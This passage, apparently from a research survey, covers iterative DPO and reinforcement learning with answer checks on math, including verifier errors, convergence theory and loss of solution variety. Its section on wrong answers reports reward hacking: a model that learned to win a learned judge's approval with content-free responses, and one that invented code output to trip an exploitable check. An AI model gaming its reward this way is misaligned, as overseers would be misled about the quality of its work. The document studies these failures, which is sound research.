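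Responses became too long in chat, while online DPO on mathematics sometimes collapsed into very short solutions, especially when the reference model stayed fixed or training was fast. Short solutions were more often correct at first, so chosen solutions were shorter on average than rejected ones. Each problem has its own solution, but pairs from all the problems can together teach the model to prefer brevity. If the model shortens its solutions too much, it leaves out reasoning it needs. When the reference model was updated, the runs stayed stable and solutions gradually became longer.

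In chat training, responses grew longer because Athene-RM-8B gives long responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep, but they did not remove the length bias from the training. The chat scores in the table therefore come from models selected to limit this bias.

When math solutions became too short, fewer of them were correct, and the reward on validation problems dropped. A developer who tracks this reward can stop the run or go back to an earlier model. When chat responses become too long, the reward rises, so the drift looks like progress. Detecting it requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge, such as response length, human comparisons or a test with known answers.

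### How chat training affects mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other task and combined the two kinds of training. All these runs used DPO with new samples after every step.

| | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
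| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 67.2 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

Chat training alone cut MATH-500 accuracy by 12.4 points, which is more than five standard errors and much larger than Llama 2 70B's loss on GSM8K. Chat training after math training erased the whole gain and left the model 14 points below its starting score. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the model starting to optimize for the reward model's preferences. They don't show how many of the lost problems the model could no longer solve and how many it solved without giving the answer in the required form. The results for Qwen2.5 suggest that format alone can change accuracy by many points.

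Math training mildly improved chat performance. It raised the Arena-Hard score by 7.1 points, and when it followed chat training, it raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.8% to 71.9%. Both chat tests include questions about mathematics and code, which may explain the gains.

Mixing math and chat prompts in every batch avoided most of the loss of accuracy. The resulting model came within 1.4 points of math-only training on MATH-500 and beat chat-only training on both chat tests. Accuracy therefore drops when nothing in the training data rewards correct answers, and using a learned judge does not by itself cause the drop.

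The last row of the table shows that win rate is a poor measure of mathematical ability. After chat training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family by 19 points on AlpacaEval but solved barely half as many MATH-500 problems.

### Correct answers that the check rejects

Answer checks also make errors, mostly false negatives (rejecting correct solutions) rather than false positives (accepting incorrect ones). *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checks, including Math-Verify, on the output of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checks accepted were correct, but they accepted only about 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set of problems. For example, a rule may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours. The checks rejected a larger share of correct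 answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

Many of the failures come from formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran them through four checks. The most tolerant check accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify, tested in two configurations, accepted 79.9% in its default configuration and 53.8% in the other, the lowest of the four. In the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. These variants are less common in real solutions than in the test, so the figures are not error rates in training.

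In preference training, a false negative can put a correct solution on the rejected side of a pair. Let q be the share of the model's solutions that are correct and f the share of correct solutions that the check rejects. If the check accepts no wrong answers, the share of rejected solutions that are actually correct is

f · q / ( f · q + 1 − q )

*Checking the Checkers* cites a measurement on MATH-500 in which a rule-based check rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones. With f = 0.104, the formula gives the following shares:

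| Correct solutions (q) | Rejected solutions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 66% |

The same check thus supplies worse pairs as the model improves, because real mistakes become rare while wrongly rejected answers don't. This calculation assumes that the errors are spread evenly over problems, but they cluster on problems whose answers are hard to parse. If the check rejects every solution to such a problem, that problem usually yields no pairs. Still, *Checking the Checkers* also reports an audit of 226,000 rejected solutions from *TinyV* (2025), in which 38.5% were correct. Having a small model re-examine the rejections during reinforcement learning raised the average score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

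The damage stays limited because a model can learn to avoid most false negatives. When both solutions in a pair are correct but write the answer differently, the model learns to use the form that the check accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with reinforcement learning on chains of additions and subtractions. They made an otherwise perfect check reject correct solutions that used a common way of typesetting formulas. Training slowed while the model stopped using that typesetting, but the model then reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect check.

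### Wrong answers that a model can learn to get accepted

False positives are more dangerous, but there are few ways to produce them on purpose under an answer check. A flawed solution usually passes only if it ends in the right number, for example by a lucky guess or from memory, and wording can't make a wrong number match. However, one check in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was at least 10,000. Math-Verify rejected all of these.

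A learned judge reads the whole response, so anything in the response can influence its score. In the measurement on MATH-500 that *Checking the Checkers* cites, a language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. If such errors were random, they would shrink the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions to

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

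This gives 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule-based check. Training can succeed at much lower values. In another experiment covered by the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. However, a judge's errors are usually not random, so a model can learn to exploit them in a way it can't with random reversals.

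Egashira and colleagues tested exploitable errors by making their check accept any response that contained a certain word, whether the answer was right or wrong. With one word, the model kept most of its correct reasoning and added the word, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With another, the model wrote imitation computer code and invented its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect check. The share of wrong responses accepted at the start did not predict these outcomes, because a rare error can become common once the model learns to exploit it.

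Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a real judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to re-examine solutions that Math-Verify had rejected. Without special training, this second judge raised the average over six math tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning helped it recognise more correct answers on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same solutions fell. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to earn rewards with responses that had no mathematical content. With Math-Verify alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

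A learned judge trained to return only a verdict, with no written reasoning before it, did not fail and stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment for a whole run. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge without special training also seemed safe during reinforcement learning, but when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, it accepted empty or meaningless responses more than a fifth of the time. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to learn to produce such responses. If so, a stronger model could exploit the same judge.

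## What the cases share and why gains shrink

The first round produced between 59% and 79% of the total gain in the runs with Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, although the three teams used different problems and ways of choosing preference pairs.

| Seed model and test | Rounds | Gain in round 1 | Total gain | Share from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 4 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 67% |
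| Llama 2 70B, MATH | 3 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B, ARC-Challenge | 3 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 79% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, GSM8K | 3 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 63% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, MATH | 3 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 3 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 66% |

If every round helped equally, the first would account for 25% of the gain over four rounds and 33% of the gain over three. Over the four chat rounds in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the first round contributed only 2.4 of the 13.9 points gained, or 17%.

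The later rounds have less in common. Llama 2's gains shrank with each round. Gemma gained slightly more in its third round than in its second on both tests. That difference is small enough to be noise, but it may also have arisen because each round used new problems and some samples came from the previous model. Qwen2.5-7B also gained more in its third round, but only because of a jump on Minerva-Math.

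Some of the first round's larger gain has little to do with mathematics. A model learns early to put its answer where the checker can extract it, and Pang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best in the first round. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model that judged its own steps is an exception, gaining only 0.2 of its 3.8 points on MATH in the first preference round. It may already have made the easy gains in fine-tuning, which had just raised its score by 17.8 points. But Gemma had also gone through extensive fine-tuning, and its first round still brought most of the improvement.

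### Problems that stop supplying pairs

As in the calculation for Qwen's rising temperature, a problem with solve rate p yields a preference pair from N samples with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Solve rate p | 8 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The formula is symmetric in success and failure rates, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time has the same 26% chance of yielding a pair from 30 samples as one it solves 99% of the time.

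With 30 samples per problem, nearly every problem keeps yielding preference pairs until the model solves it more than 90% of the time. The model therefore has almost nothing left to learn from the easy problems that drop out. Losing them matters only if the model has mastered its training problems but still fails similar test problems.

The shrinking supply of pairs on ARC-Challenge fits this explanation, but the steady supply on GSM8K and MATH does not. At ten pairs per problem, at least 5,500 of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems must have yielded pairs in each round.

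The number of pairs can stay steady even when there are few different mistakes, because Pang and colleagues reuse the few remaining wrong solutions to fill the pairs.

### What one perfect round would do

When the reference π₀ is the previous round's model, the ideal result of a DPO round gives a solution y the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the previous model solved the problem with probability p, the new model's correct solutions have a total probability of p · e^(1/β) / Z, and its wrong ones (1 − p) / Z. Dividing the first by the second cancels Z and gives the new odds of a correct answer:

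p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each perfect round therefore multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for Gemma at β = 0.1.

| Solve rate before | After one perfect round | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) solves the same equation for β. Raising a solve rate from 10% to 90% takes a β of 0.23, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes 0.45. The value of 0.1 used for Llama 2 on GSM8K and for Gemma therefore allows much larger changes than those targets require.

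DPO with an answer check pushes correct and incorrect solutions further apart than a reward difference of 1 would. In the Bradley-Terry model, that difference means the correct solution wins 73% of comparisons, but with an answer check it wins every time. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two solutions grows, and no finite gap minimizes it.

In theory, nearly all the gain should come in round 1, and accuracy should end close to 100% on every problem that the model can solve even occasionally. Llama 2 instead gained 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points on GSM8K in successive rounds and stopped near 82%. The divergence penalty can't explain the slower progress.

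### What the convergence theorems leave open

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that each ideal round of iterative DPO brings the model closer to an optimal model π*:

D(π*‖π_new) ≤ D(π*‖π_old) − D(π_new‖π_old)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance as in the penalty. The proof requires π* to earn the highest possible reward. The paper also defines π* as proportional to e^r, which doesn't meet this condition, because repeated rounds overshoot such a model. With two responses worth 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the first round lands exactly on it at 73% and the second moves past it to 88%. The inequality does hold if π* always answers correctly.

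With an answer check, the distance can be calculated directly. Let π* be the seed model restricted to its correct solutions. An ideal round leaves the proportions among correct solutions unchanged, so the distance is −log p, where p is the solve rate. The theorem guarantees progress without giving a rate, but in this case progress is very fast. For a problem with a 1% solve rate, one round at β = 0.1 reduces the distance from 4.6 to 0.005.

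*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a 2026 paper, shows that iterated DPO can also cycle when preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles could arise with a learned judge but not with an answer check, which always ranks correct solutions above wrong ones.

In a theory that allows for limited data, gains do shrink gradually. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with noisy preferences and a simple class of models that includes the ideal one. If each round has enough new samples from the current model, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per round, because samples from a better model are more informative about the target. Getting within ε of the target then takes a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² when all the samples come from the seed model.

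The Llama 2 scores fit well with a pattern in which the distance to a ceiling shrinks by a constant factor each round. If every round closed two thirds of the remaining distance, a total gain of 26 points over four rounds would split into 17.6, 5.9, 2.0 and 0.7. The actual gains differ from these by at most 1.1 points, about one standard error. But many other curves that level off would fit four numbers equally well, and the theory is about error in the model's parameters, not test accuracy. It also doesn't explain why the ceiling was 82%.

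Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a comparable result for GRPO with a reference fixed at the initial model. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the size of each update depends on the current solve rate:

p_new = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp( −1 / (β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)) ) )

Here p₀ is the initial solve rate, p is the current one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that any solve rate this process can settle at is higher than p₀, as long as p₀ is neither 0 nor 1. The square root is at most about 0.5, so at β = 0.1 an ideal update multiplies the initial odds by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million.

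Mroueh then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with that β for one pass through the data. The average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates barely changed on questions the model had never solved, as the theory predicts. On the others, some rates rose quickly to 100% and some oscillated. The average distance from the predicted values shrank for a while and then stopped shrinking, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The theory allows for such errors but doesn't predict their size, so it leaves most of the real learning curve unexplained.

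Real rounds fall short of the ideal partly because training is brief and makes only small changes to the model. Gemma reached its best score after a few hundred steps, and higher learning rates destroyed its reasoning. The model also can't learn from a correct solution it never writes. A perfect round would raise a solve rate of 0.01% to 69%, but at a rate of 0.01%, 30 samples have only a 0.3% chance of including a correct solution. Finally, the formula applies to problems in the training set, while the test uses different ones.

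### Training problems and test problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured accuracy on both training and test problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500. The table shows average single-sample accuracy in percent.

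| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 75.4 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 76.3 |

The first 150 steps produced half of the gain on the 2,000 training problems, 82% of the gain on held-out problems and 95% of the gain on MATH-500. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on held-out problems. The model kept improving after its test scores began to flatten, but mostly on the problems it was trained on.

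The starting score on MATH-500 is suspiciously low. Tu and colleagues measured 64.2% for the same untrained model, so about 30 points of the first gain may come from the prompt and the answer format. Even with 64.2% as the starting score, the first 150 steps produce 84% of the improvement.

At 128 problems per step, 150 steps are almost ten passes through the training set. Llama 2 was trained on its GSM8K problems about as often, with ten pairs per problem in each of four rounds. Gemma was trained on one pair per problem, with a different problem set each round, and its gains held up better in the third round. Poor transfer is therefore a good candidate explanation for Llama 2's plateau, but the evidence for it comes from a different model trained with GRPO. An easy way to test it would be to record accuracy on the training problems after each DPO round.

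The same table shows that training falls far short of the ideal even on the problems it uses. After 450 steps, the model still failed more than half of its training problems on a typical attempt, although before this training it had solved 67% of them at least once in 256 samples.

### Fewer ways to solve a problem

Rounds may also raise accuracy mostly by making the model repeat solutions it could already find. In *Progress or Regress*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, MATH, Python programming and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 solutions per problem and trained on them with SFT, DPO or the two in alternation.

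Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds, counting the initial fine-tuning as one. DPO or the alternating method did best where more than half of the model's samples were correct after that fine-tuning, while SFT did best below half in every case except Mistral on MATH. This agrees with the experiments on the NLL term, where imitation helped most when the seed model was weak at the task.

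The remaining tests all use Mistral 7B. Wu, Li and Liu collected the test problems that the fine-tuned starting model had failed but a later model solved with greedy decoding. The starting model solved nearly all of these problems when given up to 64 attempts at each. They conclude that the rounds taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce and added hardly any new problem-solving ability.

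This test proves nothing on the multiple-choice questions, because 64 random guesses among five options will almost certainly include the right one. It is more convincing on GSM8K and MATH. Still, a problem that a model has just learned to solve is likely one it had nearly solved before, so we would expect a high success rate over many attempts even if the model was gradually gaining new abilities.

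The variety of solutions fell in every round on all three measures: the share of distinct word sequences, the differences in meaning between solutions and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. It fell among both correct and incorrect solutions. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than SFT did.

Wu, Li and Liu trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra problems in MATH to see whether the improvement carried over to harder material. SFT and the alternating method lowered accuracy there, but DPO raised it. They still count the DPO result as a regression because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They define that gap as the difference between the two accuracies, divided by the accuracy on the easiest level. By this definition, the gap can widen even when the model improves on hard problems. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest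 problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap grows from 0.75 to 0.78.

The one run with Llama 2 70B, which used the alternating method, also contradicts the more pessimistic interpretation. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell after the fourth round and its solutions became less varied, but accuracy on MATH improved. The loss of variety is the better-supported finding and is consistent with the fall in entropy that Lanchantin and colleagues measured.

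An ideal round would not cause that loss, because it multiplies the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor, so a rare correct approach keeps its share. Dymetman argues that real models collapse because they can't represent this ideal. A model can easily learn to write one correct solution, since it only has to favour one token at each step, but keeping all the correct solutions in their old proportions while removing all the wrong ones is much harder. When β is small, the objective rewards higher accuracy almost regardless of what happens to variety, so training pushes the model toward writing one correct solution.

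In a small example of this effect, a model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model uses only the previous symbol to generate the next, so it has no direct access to the first symbol when it writes the last. With β = 0.2, the best model that Dymetman found puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it writes 000 97% of the time and almost never writes the other eight correct sequences. Real language models use far more context, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. If it is right, the danger grows with each round, because updating the reference t times ideally has the same effect as dividing β by t.

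### Can training reach problems the seed model never solves?

The largest study of this question, by Yue and colleagues, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them once the number of samples, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva-Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

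Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model produced valid solutions to five of the six clear cases, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing doesn't explain the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

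In their run on Omni-MATH, pass@256 on held-out problems fell from 69.1% at the start to 68.3%, 66.6% and 63.9% at steps 150, 300 and 450. The total drop is about three standard errors by Wang's rule. The first 150 steps raised single-sample accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, while the next 300 raised single-sample accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is based on the idea that most training runs stop too early and use tasks the base model already handles well. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, specifically puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters.

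In a related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. When progress stalled or scores dropped, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy and restarted the optimizer. Average accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the seed model kept boxing its answers when the instructions required tags. The report measures average scores, not pass@k at large k, so it shows that gains can continue for a long time but not that the model can solve new kinds of problem.

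*RL Grokking Recipe* offers a cleaner test, using a family of synthetic programming puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never fully solved in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. The original model may still have had a small chance of success, since a model with a solve rate of 0.1% would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time. In practice, though, ordinary training would have had nothing to reward. More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

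The two sides mostly studied different tasks. A base model that solves 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts can gain at most four percentage points in pass@256, while a puzzle family that starts at zero has far more room for improvement. For preference rounds on GSM8K and MATH, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues. The Gemma models lost their advantage over the seed model beyond about 16 samples, and majority-vote accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B stayed flat after the first round. Neither result shows the outright loss of coverage seen with longer GRPO training, possibly because three DPO rounds are too few to cause it.

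### Which remedies fit which cause

| Remedy | What it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New problems in each round | Poor transfer, mastered problems | Gemma run, with no control that reused problems |
| Higher sampling temperature | Too few wrong solutions, low variety | Direct comparison in reinforcement learning only |
| Samples from the previous model | Low variety | One comparison with Gemma |
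| More frequent new samples | Outdated pairs | Several runs with Llama 3.1 8B |
| Newer reference model | Too little movement from the seed model | One comparison with Gemma, resets in reinforcement learning |
| More samples per problem | No correct solution found | Gemma runs with 6, 12 and 30 samples |
| Solutions from a stronger model | Problems out of reach | Pass@k comparison by Yue and colleagues |

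The evidence is strongest for sampling new solutions frequently. In the runs with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy but did not stop entropy from falling, so it keeps the preference pairs relevant but does not keep the solutions varied.

The effect of raising the sampling temperature is harder to judge because the Llama 2 and six-round Qwen runs had no constant-temperature versions for comparison. In *Scaling Up RL*, a temperature of 1.2 gave steadier progress than lower settings both early and late in training, and 0.6 made the early stage unstable, but the team found that a high temperature only delays the fall in entropy. Yue and colleagues tried to reverse the fall after training by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the higher temperature did not recover all of the lost variety.

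Updating the reference model made a large difference for Gemma, and the resets in *Scaling Up RL* also revived stalled training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with steadily lowering β, which in theory should work just as well, in chat training with a learned reward. Lowering β beat a constant β but did not match the resets. The paper's explanation is that a new reference keeps the model near responses that the reward model scores reliably, a benefit that should matter less when the reward comes from checking answers. Nobody has run the comparison on mathematics with DPO.

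Sampling more solutions per problem can produce rare correct ones, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Gemma gained little beyond 12 samples per problem. Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32 in GRPO and got a somewhat higher pass@128, but it was still below the base model's. A variant that discards problems the model always or never solves, and samples until each batch is full, needed three to six times as many samples. It scored slightly higher with one attempt but lower with 256.

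Training on a stronger model's solutions avoids the search altogether. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored clearly higher than the base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. This is the only remedy in the table with good evidence of extending the range of math problems a model can solve, but it means the model no longer learns from its own solutions.

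Using new problems is the least tested of the obvious remedies for shrinking gains. A fair test would train the same seed model once on a fixed problem set and once on fresh problem sets, with the same number of preference pairs in each run.
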